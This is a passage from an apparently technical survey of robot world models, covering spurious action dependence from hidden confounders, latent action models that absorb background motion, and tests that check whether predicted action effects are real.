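The difference in prediction scores was far larger. With the mouse in unfamiliar starting states, the average log-likelihood was 11.2 for the sparse model and about −1.5 billion for the dense one. Confident mistakes can lower the log-likelihood without limit, even when they concern something that barely affects the choice of action, so prediction scores can greatly exaggerate how much a planner gains from a sparse model.

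### Links that hold only in some states

A robot can push a block only while touching it. CDL learns one graph for all situations, so the graph has to include a link from the robot's action to the block. The model then takes the action as an input when predicting the block, even when the robot is across the room, and can again fit chance correlations between the two. *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes general dependencies, which describe what can affect what, from state-specific dependencies, which describe what affects what in a particular state. The general graph contains every link that is active in at least one state.

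In common robot benchmarks, a general graph may have almost no links to remove. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) examined eight simulated tasks, such as spinning an object with a robotic finger. They used the simulator's equations to calculate how each part of the next state responds to small changes in the current state and action. Every component of the action affected every state variable at some point. In four of the tasks, every link between state variables was also active at some point. In the other four, up to 19% of these links were never active.

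Many links were inactive some of the time, usually because they depended on contact. For example, the finger affected the object while pushing it but not while the object spun freely. These tasks contain only the robot and the things it handles, so they provide little evidence about settings with weather or distant traffic, where some links should always be absent.

Pandaram and colleagues also trained ordinary dense networks on these tasks. The networks had far fewer inactive links than the true dynamics, even when training included the correct response to each input. Penalising the strength of all links removed more links but made predictions worse. Penalising only the links that are inactive in the true dynamics did not make predictions worse, but it requires the simulator's equations. A very weak false link causes little error in a single step, but the researchers expect such errors to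 build up over many steps.

A model can handle these changes by learning several graphs and switching between them. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a door that opens when pushed unless it is locked. The paper's model sorts states into groups and learns a separate graph for each, without needing labels for locked and unlocked states. It also changes individual variables to check which others respond.

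They tested it in a version of the chemistry task where the links depend on the state. With two objects disturbed by noise, it predicted 63% of colours correctly in unfamiliar states, compared with 36% for CDL and 31% for a plain dense network. FCDL, an earlier method that also learns several graphs, reached 58%. The difference between the new method and FCDL is well within the variation between runs, but both clearly beat CDL, which learns only one graph. With six noisy objects, the new method's lead over CDL shrank to 8 percentage points (50% against 42%).

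Sorting states into groups leaves less data for each graph. If 100 transitions per action are spread evenly over ten groups, each group has ten per action, and about 12 of 100 irrelevant variables will again differ by 0.4 or more. The model may also put an unfamiliar state in the wrong group and apply the wrong graph. Zhao and colleagues prove that the groups are recoverable, assuming that a single graph fitted to all the data would contain every link from every group. This assumption may fail if the door is hardly ever unlocked, for the same reason that CDL misses rare contacts.

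*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) makes the graph depend on the candidate action as well as the state. If the candidate action is to push a red block into a blue one, the model links the gripper to the red block and the red block to the blue one. If the action is to grasp the red block, the model replaces the first link and may remove the second. An object's predicted future is the same under every action that does not reach it. This prevents spurious dependence on those actions, provided the model has correctly learned which objects each action reaches.

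### Why sparsity cannot remove a confounder

All these methods keep an input if it improves predictions enough, but an input can improve predictions without being a cause. Wang gives the example of umbrella sales, which help predict rain.

At the junction with the hidden countdown, where the recorded chance of green was 0.9 after moving and 0.1 after waiting, the action's score is

log 2 + 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.37

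This score is far above a threshold of 0.01. A threshold high enough to remove the link would also remove the real link at the junction with the road sensor, because both have the same score.

CDL's proof for action links assumes that the action has no causes, so it does not cover drivers who respond to a hidden countdown. Yu and colleagues leave unobserved confounders to future work, and Kori and Russo also assume there are none so that they can focus on recovering the causal structure.

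Comparing behaviour policies, as Tomar and colleagues do, can sometimes work where sparsity fails, although their setting has no hidden variables. Suppose a second, less attentive group of drivers moves forward with probability 0.7 when the countdown reads "soon" and 0.3 when it reads "late". At the first junction, the chance of green after moving falls from 0.9 to 0.7, while the overall chance of green remains 0.5. At the junction with the sensor, the chance of green after moving is 0.9 for any group of drivers, and the overall chance of green rises if they move more often. The comparison can distinguish the junctions only if the groups respond differently to the countdown.

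## Actions inferred from video that absorb background events

The models discussed so far learned from recordings that list each action, but ordinary video has no such list. A clip of someone washing up shows the hands moving but contains no commands that a robot could carry out, and collecting robot recordings with such commands takes trained operators and repeated calibration. Developers therefore train world models on plain video by inferring a latent action, a code that stands in for the missing action, for each pair of frames. If that code also absorbs background events, the world model learns to treat them as something the agent does.

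### How a latent action model works

A latent action model consists of two networks. An inverse model receives two successive frames, o and o′, and computes a code z. A forward model receives only the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame:

z = inverse(o, o′)

predicted o′ = forward(o, z)

Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average squared difference between the predicted and true second frames. The code is usually much smaller than a frame, so the inverse model can't easily copy the whole second frame into it. If only the agent moves, the shortest description of the change is the agent's movement, so the code comes to match the action. LAPO, a 2023 method that most later ones build on, worked this way in video games.

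A world model can then train on the codes as if they were actions. To plan with real actions, developers fit a mapping from actions to codes on a small labelled dataset. With such a mapping, the model in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) planned about as well as models trained on recorded actions.

The training objective does not distinguish the agent's motion from other motion. If a car passes behind a robot arm, information about the car reduces the prediction error just as information about the arm does, so the inferred action code can include both. A planner that searches over codes can then select one for which the model predicts that the car drives away, much as Trajectory Transformer's search selected a lucky response from the environment.

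### When background motion outweighs the agent's

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, replaced the networks with linear functions so that they could work out the result exactly. Each frame is a list of numbers, and

o′ = o + q + ε

where q is the change due to the agent's action and ε is every other change. If neither is correlated with the current frame, training amounts to principal component analysis of q + ε, a standard method that finds the directions in which data varies most. The code keeps those directions, whatever caused the variation.

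Suppose the arm's movement has a variance of 1, a passing car's movement has a variance of 4, and the code is a single number. A code that describes the arm leaves an error of 4, while one that describes the car leaves an error of 1, so training favors the code that describes the car. A code with two numbers can describe both movements, but training doesn't require it to use a separate number for each. If a is the arm's movement and c is the car's, the pair (a + c, a − c) allows perfect reconstruction, but changing either number moves both the arm and the car.

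In simulations with eight-dimensional actions, Zhang and colleagues found that unstructured noise did little harm even at half the strength of the agent's signal. Coordinated motion from another agent was more damaging. An eight-number code excluded this motion when it was half as strong as the agent's own, but when it was twice as strong, codes of every size captured it before the agent's motion.

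The behaviour policy also affects what the code captures. When the current frame largely determines the action, the forward model can predict the action's effect without the code, so the code holds only the part of the action that the frame doesn't predict. Expert demonstrations are therefore a poor source of latent actions, for the same reason that the Push-T recordings led a model to make little use of its action input.

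### Why the next background enters the code

Background motion can enter the code even when it is weaker than the agent's. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) add an explicit exogenous state, such as the background's, to the linear model. They prove that if this state causes some variation in every direction of the frame's representation, no code that minimises reconstruction error can be independent of the next exogenous state.

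The proof uses the fact that the next background appears only in the second frame, which the forward model doesn't receive. The forward model can therefore get information about that background only through the code. If a code leaves this information out, letting the inverse model pass on the part of the second frame that the forward model can use would reduce the error, so that code is not optimal.

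Lee and colleagues also split the average strength of the background noise into two factors:

noise strength = P × average squared change in the representation when it does

A car that appears in a tenth of transitions and causes an average squared change of 30 when it does contributes an average of 3 per transition, more than an arm that causes a squared change of 1 every time. Developers can reduce the car's contribution by choosing a representation that responds less to passing cars. The recommended representation is features from a pretrained image network such as DINOv2, rather than raw pixels.

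One test for leakage in a neural network used LAPA, a published latent action model, and robot videos with edited copies in which a different robot makes the same movements. LAPA inferred a code from an original first frame and an edited second frame, and its forward model then used that code to predict what followed the original first frame. If the code described only the movement, the prediction would show the original robot in its new position. Instead, it resembled the edited frame, with the other robot in it. Its similarity to the original second frame was 7.3 decibels below that of a normal reconstruction, whereas its similarity to the edited second frame was only 1.9 decibels below the equivalent figure. The test shows that the code can carry appearance. It doesn't show how much this matters in ordinary use, since robots don't change bodies between frames in real video.

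### Losses under distracting backgrounds

The Distracting Control Suite is a set of simulated movement tasks, such as making a two-legged cheetah run, with natural videos playing in the background. In *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning*, Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) trained LAPO on 5,000 expert trajectories for each of four tasks. They then trained a policy to imitate the inferred codes and fine-tuned it using the true actions for at most 2.5% of the trajectories. A score of 1 means the policy performs as well as one trained on all the true actions.

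The average score fell from 0.35 with plain backgrounds to 0.13 with moving ones, and to 0.08 when the camera also moved and the colours changed. These scores measure how useful the codes are for imitation, so they are only indirect evidence about planning.

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, measured the background's influence by freezing either the agent's motion or the background's and recording how much the code changed. For LAPO, the background accounted for 76% of the combined response.

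In *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (July 2026) examined DreamDojo, a robot world model pretrained on human video with latent actions. Two identical frames should produce a latent action code near zero, but DreamDojo's latent action model responded substantially both to identical frames and to small artificial camera shifts. Codes from the same video also tended to be more alike than codes for the same kind of action in different videos.

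The researchers then gave the finished world model a robot action of zero. The robot should have stayed still, but it kept moving. They tracked points on the robot and nearby objects and compared their paths with a still image. The discrepancy averaged 10.71 pixels for the 2-billion-parameter version and 9.36 for the 14-billion-parameter one, so the larger model helped only slightly. This measure covers only the foreground, so it doesn't show whether distant background objects also respond to the robot's action.

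Some models do better on a similar check. In *DreamX* (2026), setting the latent action to zero largely stopped the motion and left the scene intact, though the evidence is a set of example videos.

### Repair with a few true action labels

In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues first tried to improve LAPO without labels. Their version, LAOM, predicts compressed features instead of pixels and compares frames up to ten steps apart. They also enlarged the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. When the background explains more of the change between frames than the agent does, a small code leaves out the action instead of the irrelevant detail it is meant to exclude. With these changes, the true action could be read from the code eight times as accurately, but the policy's performance only about doubled, probably because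 the larger code also described everything else that moved.

They then used the 2.5% of the data that had labels to train the model to predict the true action from the code. The policies already used these labels at a later stage, so this required no new data. Performance rose by a factor of 4.2 on average, to a score of 0.44.

Even with the labels, Nikulin and colleagues could still reconstruct the background videos from the model's internal features. Lee and colleagues' theory suggests why this information can survive. They prove that predicting labels makes codes more consistent across backgrounds, but the guarantee covers the whole code only if the label has at least as many dimensions as the code. An action label with a few dimensions leaves most of an 8,192-dimensional code unconstrained.

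Most internet video also has no action labels, so they have to come from another source. When Nikulin and colleagues pretrained on three simulated bodies and used labels from a fourth, the result was no better than imitating the few labelled trajectories directly.

### Repair with objects and masks

Klepach and colleagues used a network to divide each video into objects, then trained the latent action model only on the objects that best predicted the action. Choosing these objects required a few labelled trajectories. With moving backgrounds, the method recovered half of the performance lost to distraction, whether the model used the objects' feature vectors or the image with everything else masked out. When the camera and colours also changed, feature vectors recovered 52% of the lost performance and masking recovered 26%.

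Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, keep the whole image as input but count prediction errors only on the agent's pixels. Encoding the background then no longer reduces the training error. Their method, MaskLAM, needs a box around the agent in the first frame, from which a general-purpose segmentation model produces the remaining masks. The table shows scores under distraction, relative to the expert that recorded the data:

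| Method | Distracting Control Suite | Robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Object feature vectors | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| MaskLAM | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| LAOM with action labels | 0.57 | 0.78 |

The object-based method did worse than plain LAPO on the movement tasks here, so its earlier gains may depend on the setup.

Masks work only if the agent and the distractions occupy different pixels. A shaking camera moves the agent's pixels too, and a change of lighting alters their colour. A planner also needs to predict how a cup moves when a gripper pushes it, but a mask of the robot leaves out the cup. Xie and colleagues added MaskLAM's masks to UniVLA, another latent action model, and tested the combination on six datasets of real robot videos. On five of them, they found no improvement in the codes that UniVLA's policy uses.

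Their own method needs neither masks nor labels. It compresses each frame into a small vector and trains this vector to distinguish the frame from its neighbours in the same video. When the background looks much the same in adjacent frames, the agent's changing pose is what distinguishes them. The background's share of the code's response was 9%, compared with 19% for MaskLAM, 25% for LAOM with labels and 40% for LAOM without them. The method still recovers wrist rotation and gripper commands poorly, since these barely change the image.

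### CD-LAM

Wei and colleagues' repair, CD-LAM, combines several kinds of guidance in three stages:

1. Fine-tune the latent action model with three additional aims. Errors on the robot or hands and the objects they handle count for more than errors elsewhere. Codes for the same kind of action, such as pouring, should be similar across videos, and codes for different kinds should differ. Two identical frames should give a code near zero.
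2. Continue training the world model on the corrected codes.
3. Fit a small network that maps real robot actions to these codes, and adapt the world model to them.

This requires automatically generated masks, coarse verb labels for the videos and about 300 hours of robot recordings with actions. It reduced the residual motion under a zero action from 10.71 to 5.03 pixels in the smaller model and from 9.36 to 2.18 in the larger one. Errors in following recorded robot actions fell by 35% and 30%, respectively. One hour of human video in the first stage gave about 80% of the improvement from 1,000 hours.

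The gains were smaller when the researchers took actions from one video and applied them to another scene, which is closer to what a planner does. The error fell from 24.36 to 22.55 pixels in the smaller model and from 24.82 to 21.11 in the larger one. In a separate comparison, removing the calibration terms, including the aim for identical frames, made the code about five times as sensitive to camera shifts, yet the robot followed its actions slightly better. Reducing the background's influence on the code therefore doesn't guarantee more accurate effects.

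Xie and colleagues also found that the true arm movement was almost equally easy to read from the codes of DreamDojo and CD-LAM on all six of their real-robot datasets. This is compatible with CD-LAM's gains, because a readout of arm movement can ignore irrelevant content in the codes that a world model would use.

### Motion that always accompanies the action

People usually turn their heads towards what they reach for, so in video from a head-mounted camera the view shifts as the hand moves. A robot with a fixed camera can reach without shifting the view, but a world model trained on head-mounted video may predict a shift anyway.

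The mapping from real actions to codes removes only motion that is unrelated to the actions. In the two-number example, let c now be the camera's movement. A mapping fitted by least squares assigns each action the average code that accompanied it. If the camera moves independently of the arm and its movement averages zero, action a maps to (a, a), which the forward model decodes as the arm moving by a and the camera staying still. If the camera moves half as far as the arm on average, the same action maps to (1.5a, 0.5a), which the model decodes as the arm moving by a and the camera moving by 0.5a.

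*EgoLAM* (2026) describes a fix for video from head-mounted cameras. The forward model receives the camera's motion separately, and training penalises any information in the code that predicts that motion. The method requires measurements of the camera's position, and the hand and head must sometimes move independently. Otherwise, removing everything that predicts the camera's motion would also remove the hand's motion.

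*Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) represents each change as several motion factors instead of a single code. This can separate a hand from a passing car, but it has no basis for separating two things that always move together. Klepach and colleagues saw this problem in their robot-arm tasks, where the network grouped the arm, the hammer and the ball as one object even when it had room for more objects.

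The problem also affects models with recorded actions. *Dueling World Models* (2026) subtracts a model's average prediction over all actions, which cancels any motion that is the same whatever the agent does. Background motion that correlates with the action differs between actions, so the subtraction does not remove it. The paper names this as the method's limit.

True action labels do not solve this either. Suppose a latent action model trained on video from the junction with the hidden countdown recovered "forward" and "wait" perfectly. The world model would still predict a green light with probability 0.9 after "forward", because that is the correct conditional probability. Lee and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the behaviour policy responds only to the agent's own state.

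## Testing whether a trained model's action effects are real

Developers often cannot determine why the people or programs in their training data chose their actions, so they need to test the trained model directly on the effects it predicts for actions. The test must distinguish spurious action dependence from its opposite, action insensitivity.

One model can make both errors at once. Suppose a robot is about to lift a cup, and there is a lamp on the other side of the room. A developer runs the model twice, once with the gripper closing before the arm rises and once with it staying open. The table shows, with invented numbers, how much each variable differs between the two actions:

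| Variable | Predicted difference | Real difference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the gripper's fingers | 4 cm | 4 cm | none |
| Height of the cup | 0 cm | 10 cm | action insensitivity |
| Probability that the lamp is on | 0.4 | 0 | spurious action dependence |

A single score for how strongly the model responds to actions would hide this, because the lamp raises the score and the cup lowers it.

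### Why low prediction error rules out neither

Spurious action dependence can even improve a model's accuracy on recorded data, as it does at the junction with the hidden countdown.

A model that ignores actions can predict the recorded data as accurately as one that uses them. Suppose an agent moves along a line and steps one unit left in every recording. The rules "next position = position + action" and "next position = position − 1" both fit the recordings perfectly, but the second still predicts a step to the left when a planner considers a step to the right.

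*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version. If the recorded action is always a fixed function π of the situation s, then for any model f(s, a), the model h(s) = f(s, π(s)) ignores the action and has exactly the same error on the recordings. The proof shows only that such a model exists, so a real network may still learn the action's effect from similar situations in which the agent acted differently.

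Nam and colleagues describe what happens when the behaviour policy varies a little. Let T be the true dynamics and π(a | s) the probability that the policy chose action a. Averaging over its choices gives the usual next state:

T^π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a)

T^π is almost identical to the true result of an action in states where the policy nearly always chose that action. A model can then fit the data from those states by predicting what usually happened next and ignoring the action it receives.

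The weak response to substituted actions on Push-T fits this explanation. Nam and colleagues found the same pattern in three other simulated environments, including navigation between two rooms and inserting a peg. The predictions changed less in regions where the goal had strongly constrained the demonstrators' actions. They caution that a small response isn't necessarily wrong, since pushing harder against a wall, for example, should change very little.

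Action insensitivity explains only part of the poor results on new tasks. When models were given the true positions of objects instead of images, planning on Avoid-T was no worse than on Push-T, so some of the failure on Avoid-T with images probably came from how models interpreted unfamiliar images. In tasks requiring precise contact with objects, even models given the true positions did worse, and their prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

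The training target can also let a model ignore actions. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) points out this risk in models that learn to predict a compressed code of the future. The network that produces the target code receives a trajectory that already contains the action's effect, and the predictor may be able to match that code without using its action input.

### The fixed-start test

A more direct test changes the action and nothing else:

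1. Choose a starting state that can be recreated, and give the model the same history in every run.
2. Fix the random seed, so that all runs use the same random numbers.
3. Run the model with several actions, such as the recorded one, its reverse and doing nothing.
4. Measure how much each predicted variable differs between actions. Repeat this with other seeds and starting states, and check that the differences exceed the variation between seeds when the action stays the same.
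5. Carry out the same actions from the same start, in a simulator or in reality, and compare the real differences with the predicted ones.

Without the last step, this procedure tests only whether the model's outputs are sensitive to the action. *Magic-W0* (2026) replaced the action input to its robot model with one from another example, while keeping the scene and instruction fixed. The outputs changed, which shows that the model uses its action input. But the misleading model at the junction would pass the same test, since its probability of green drops from 0.9 to 0.1 when "wait" replaces "forward".

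Changing the input doesn't turn a conditional prediction into an interventional one. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) notes that researchers nonetheless commonly treat the resulting outputs as counterfactual predictions.

In real executions, the tester must choose actions without regard to hidden circumstances, for example by tossing a coin at each approach to the junction. With 20 approaches per action, the difference in how often the light turns green has a standard error of about 0.16. That is precise enough to show that a predicted difference of 0.8 is wrong when the true difference is zero, but detecting a false effect of 0.04 would take more than 1,000 approaches per action. Testing in a simulator avoids most of this work if the tester can restore both the simulator's state and its random numbers.

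The tester should also average over seeds. Suppose a model draws a random number between 0 and 1 and shows a green light after "forward" if the number is below 0.5, but after "wait" if it is above 0.5. With the same seed, the two actions always produce different results, but the predicted probability of green is 0.5 for both. Although these probabilities are correct, a planner that prefers green and samples only one future per action could still choose "forward" because that sample happened to show green.

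In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a model's ranking of actions against real outcomes. They took the end state of a recorded transition as the target and searched for an action near the recorded one that, according to the model, would end closer to the target. They then executed both actions from the same simulator state. In four environments, they found alternatives that the model ranked higher but that ended further from the target. Training models to avoid such misrankings raised planning success from 81.4% to 84.4% on Push-T and from 82.0% to 95.8% on a strict version of the two-room task.

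A model can also respond strongly to actions and still predict the wrong effect. In *A Case of Mistaken Identity*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) started five actions from the same simulator state with the same random noise: the demonstrated action, holding still, the opposite gripper command, a movement with one axis reversed, and a movement of half the length. They compared each action's predicted change, relative to the demonstrated action, with the simulator's results for all the alternatives.

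| Model | Size of predicted effect (1 = correct) | Agreement in direction (1 = perfect) | Matched to the right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2World | 1.23 | 0.59 | 86% |
| Prophet | 0.95 | 0.17 | 61% |
| UWM | 0.25 | 0.16 | 74% |

Prophet's effects were about the right size, but they often resembled the outcome of a different action. At moments of contact, its error was 38% higher than that of a predictor whose predictions were the same for every action. Prophet would have ranked first of the three in a test that measured only the size of the effects.

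### Doing nothing as a baseline

A tester who wants to know what an action changes has to compare it with something, and a natural choice is to do nothing. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, use this comparison to separate changes that an agent causes from changes that would have happened anyway. Let f(x, a) be the model's predicted change in observation x after action a, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

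external change = f(x, ∅)

self-caused change = f(x, a) − f(x, ∅)

The model learns from ordinary transitions, some of which must include doing nothing (∅). Its no-action prediction and the action's predicted effect add up to f(x, a), so it can be trained like any other dynamics model. Running the model a second time with ∅ and subtracting the result from f(x, a) gives the action's predicted effect.

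Wilkins and Stathis tried this in three simulations. In Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, the method attributed gravity to the environment and the sudden changes in velocity to the force on the cart. In the Atari game Freeway, it separated the movement of the player's chicken from the passing cars. In the third simulation, an agent could turn its head while standing on a platform that also rotated. The method separated the two rotations even when they cancelled out, although the platform's colour was a clue to which way the platform would turn next.

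The method depends on several conditions:

- Somebody has to decide what counts as doing nothing. For a moving car, this could mean releasing the pedals or holding the current speed, and each choice gives a different self-caused effect.
- The data must include doing nothing in all the relevant situations. If a robot never paused while holding a cup, the model has to guess what a pause would do.
- The agent must have chosen its actions using only information that the model also receives.
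- For a given observation, the external change must be the same whatever the agent does.
- The action's effect must not vary over time because of something unobserved, such as wear in a motor.

The junction violates the third condition. If "wait" counts as doing nothing, the subtraction gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which would mean the car causes most of the change in the light. The baseline therefore helps organise a fixed-start test but cannot replace real executions.

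The method also covers only one step at a time. Wilkins and Stathis suggest measuring longer effects by comparing an action with a series of null actions, but they leave this to future work. Wei and colleagues' check on DreamDojo is simpler because the correct result is known in advance. They gave the model an action of zero, and the robot kept moving.

### Robot models that show success after failing actions

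Most robot recordings show successful attempts, so a model may learn that a cup always rises when the robot raises its arm. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the term "optimism bias" for the tendency to predict success after a failing action. They kept the starting scene fixed and altered successful actions in six ways: a weak grip, an early release, a slip while carrying, shaking during contact, a tilted wrist and overshooting the object. For models that take text instructions, they described the failure in the text instead.

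The failure-preservation score is the percentage of failing actions for which a model does not show the action succeeding. An automated evaluator, which agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time, judged whether the model showed success. Of the 12 versions of robot and video models tested, nine scored below 50. The six versions that receive motor commands scored between 12.8 and 48.7.

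Extra training on successful recordings made the 2-billion-parameter version of DreamDojo worse at showing failure. Its task completion rate under normal actions rose from 14% to 92%, but its failure-preservation score fell from 48.7 to 23.1. The 14-billion-parameter version's failure-preservation score was only 12.8 both before and after this training.

A model can get a misleadingly high score if it rarely depicts a recognisable success, because it will then rarely depict a false one. Yang and colleagues gave this warning about the video model Wan2.1 after a pilot study, and Wan2.1 later had the highest score, 87.2.

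MiraBench also assumes that its altered actions would fail. Xu and colleagues checked this by executing the same six kinds of alteration at several strengths. In their simulated test set, 1,196 of the 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded, including 268 of the 280 with a slip while carrying. On a physical robot, three of the four kinds they tried always failed at the strengths tested. Some of the predicted successes that MiraBench counts as false may therefore be correct, though its robots and alterations were not identical to those Xu and colleagues used.

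Xu and colleagues propose a repair, CureWM, that fine-tunes an existing model on altered actions and the outcomes of executing them, both failures and successes. They tested it on a robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. For each action sequence that failed, they measured whether the predicted final image was closer, in a compressed image code, to a recorded success or to the recorded failure. CureWM's prediction was closer to a success for 10 of 30 failing sequences, compared with 27 of 30 for a model further trained on successes alone. The comparison model's training lasted equally long but used fewer distinct recordings.

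This image score overstates the number of false successes. Three people who didn't know which model had made each video judged the first 15 failing sequences. By majority vote, they saw success in 8 of the original model's videos and none of CureWM's, whereas the image score counted 13 and 6. Both measures still suggest that the repair helped.

A model could also reduce false successes by predicting failure more often for every action. On one set of simulated tasks, the model rated 2.5% of failing sequences as likely to succeed, but it also rated 99% of successful ones as likely to fail. On the tasks that supplied CureWM's altered actions, false successes fell from 80% to 30%, while false alarms rose from 31% to 38%. For wrist tilts, false alarms rose from 35% to 68%. But the model became better overall at telling success from failure. The probability that it rated a random success above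 a random failure rose from 0.50 to 0.74.

Alternative actions executed from the same starts as successful demonstrations were more useful than ordinary failures. With equal numbers of each, the alternatives produced a gap of 0.124 between the values predicted for successful and failing actions, compared with 0.014 for fresh failures by the robot's own policy. The failures also differed in type and timing, so the shared start may not be the only reason for the larger gap. Better predictions did not always improve behaviour. In another simulator, one version of the repair widened the gap but reduced the number of drawers opened from 28 to 17 out of 30.

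*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests altered actions without executing them. It changes the end point of a recorded movement, has the model generate a video, and scores the video with another model trained on human labels of visible defects, such as an object rising after a missed grasp. Reinforcement learning to reduce these defects lowered the share of videos with interaction defects from 48.12% to 6.25% on 160 altered actions. However, a video can look physically plausible and still show the wrong outcome, especially if the robot hides the point of contact.

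DreamTrue was also used to estimate how often four robot policies succeed. Across 240 simulated episodes, its estimated success rates were off by 7.08 percentage points on average, compared with 12.92 for another model, Ctrl-World. Of the 144 episodes that failed, DreamTrue showed success in 12 and Ctrl-World in 26. These figures do not isolate the effect of training on altered actions, because the models differ in other ways and DreamTrue's training data included recordings from the same simulator.

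### Adding variables that should not change

The main scores in these studies measure whether the model correctly predicts the success or failure of the robot's task, so they mostly detect missing dependence on actions. A model could predict every dropped cup correctly and still wrongly predict that a lamp turns on whenever the gripper closes.

A test for spurious action dependence has to include exogenous variables, which the action does not actually affect. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a related requirement for counterfactual predictions the same-world constraint. If background factors change along with the action, the model has not isolated the action's effect.

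Some tests have looked at the background informally. *EA-WM* (2026) kept the first frame fixed and swapped both the instruction and the robot's trajectory. In its published example, the robot moved differently while the surrounding scene stayed largely the same.

*Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) proposes a numerical measure of spurious action effects. A model generates the start of a video, then continues it twice with the same random noise but different actions. The measure penalises any difference between the two continuations in places and at times that the action could not have affected. A simulator restarted from the same state shows which differences are real. The paper describes the method but does not yet report experiments.

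This kind of test also needs training data from which the model could have learned a false link. If the behaviour policy chose its actions at random, the model had little opportunity to learn one except from chance correlations, and a good score is weak evidence of how it would handle ordinary recordings. A tester could build a simulated junction in which the demonstrator sees the countdown and the model doesn't, then check whether the predicted light changes with the action.

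The tester also has to decide which variables are exogenous, and for how long. A car two streets away may be unaffected by the action for three seconds but not for thirty. In a simulator, the tester can check this by repeating each run with the same random numbers and a different action. In video, the test should measure the state of the lamp rather than the brightness of its pixels, because the arm may actually block the view or cast a shadow. The Shapley test for traffic forecasts avoids some of these difficulties because a later action can never affect an earlier moment.

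Testers need to report this result alongside the model's sensitivity to real effects, because a model that ignores actions would never predict that an action changes an exogenous variable.

### When training increases sensitivity

A common remedy for action insensitivity is to make the model respond more strongly to its action input. This could worsen spurious action dependence, because it may amplify false effects along with real ones. That is an inference from how the methods work, since none of these studies measures the effect on exogenous variables.

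Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between a model's predictions with and without the action. At the junction, the odds of green after "forward" are 9 to 1 in the recordings. A guidance strength of 1.5 would raise these odds to the power of 1.5, giving 27 to 1. The predicted probability of green would rise from 0.90 to 0.96 after "forward" and fall from 0.10 to 0.04 after "wait", although the true interventional probability is 0.5 for both actions.

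The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tried several ways of amplifying Prophet's response to actions. Multiplying the action signal by 1.5 slightly increased the error in the handled object's final appearance, and two kinds of guidance increased it by 22% and 42%. None of the three made it easier to match predicted outcomes to the right actions. These results show that amplification can strengthen wrong effects, but they concern the handled object, not the background.

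Another approach trains the model so that a separate network can recover the action from the predicted change. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can mislead, because the model may encode the action in its predictions in a way that has no counterpart in real transitions. To detect this, the paper trains one network to recover actions from real transitions and another to recover them from predicted transitions, then tests each network on the other kind. If the network trained on predicted transitions works well on those but badly on real ones, the model is encoding the action in a way that real transitions do not.

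Even this check could miss a false link in the recordings. At the junction, a green light accompanied "forward" in 90% of cases, so a network could infer the action from the light in both real and predicted transitions. Using the light would improve its guesses only slightly if the car's own movement already revealed the action.

Training on real differences between actions should carry less risk. Zhou and colleagues trained a small addition to Prophet on pairs of simulated outcomes from the same starting state, which raised the share of predictions matched to the right action from 55% to 71%. The improvement disappeared when they paired actions with the wrong outcomes. If a lamp behaves identically in both simulated outcomes, the pair also provides evidence that the action doesn't affect the lamp.

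*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes a method that does not require repeated executions from the same start. The researchers added random noise to a robot's actions while recording, so background events should coincide with the noise only by chance. They then trained the model so that its predictions changed with the noise as the real videos did. On DROID, a real-world robot setup, the correlation between success rates in the model and on the robot rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

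## Learning which effects are real by acting

The most reliable test in the previous section was to carry out actions chosen without regard to hidden circumstances. An agent that collects its own training data does something close to this all the time. In online reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards while acting in the environment rather than from a fixed set of recordings. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) argues that conditional and interventional predictions are the same for such an agent.

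### Why an agent's own records are different

Let h be everything the agent's program used to choose an action, including its current observation and its memory. The program draws action a with probability π(a | h), and any randomness comes from a random number generator that has no connection to the world. Let s be a hidden fact. By Bayes' rule,

P(s | h, a) = P(s | h) π(a | h) / Σ_s′ P(s′ | h) π(a | h) = P(s | h)

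The policy cancels because it doesn't depend on s. Once h is known, the action reveals nothing more about the hidden fact, so for any outcome y

P(y | h, a) = Σ_s P(s | h) P(y | h, s, a) = P(y | h, do(a))

*Counterfactual World Models* uses the same condition on information. Schulte and Poupart give a reason to expect an online agent to meet it: the same program learns and acts, so it has the same inputs for both. Random exploration doesn't violate the condition, because it affects only the action.

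An agent that drives itself at the junction can't see the hidden countdown, so half of its moves will come on "soon", however often it moves. It therefore learns the correct probability of green, 0.5, for both actions.

Schulte and Poupart give an example from hockey. A player close to the goal is healthy with probability 1/2, and so is the opposing goalkeeper. The player shoots only when healthy, and a shot scores only if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper isn't. A coach who learns from match records, which don't mention health, finds that half of all shots from close range go in. If the coach ordered a shot every time, only a quarter would go in. The player, who knows their own health, learns that a shot scores half the time when they are healthy, and ordering a healthy player to shoot would give the same rate.

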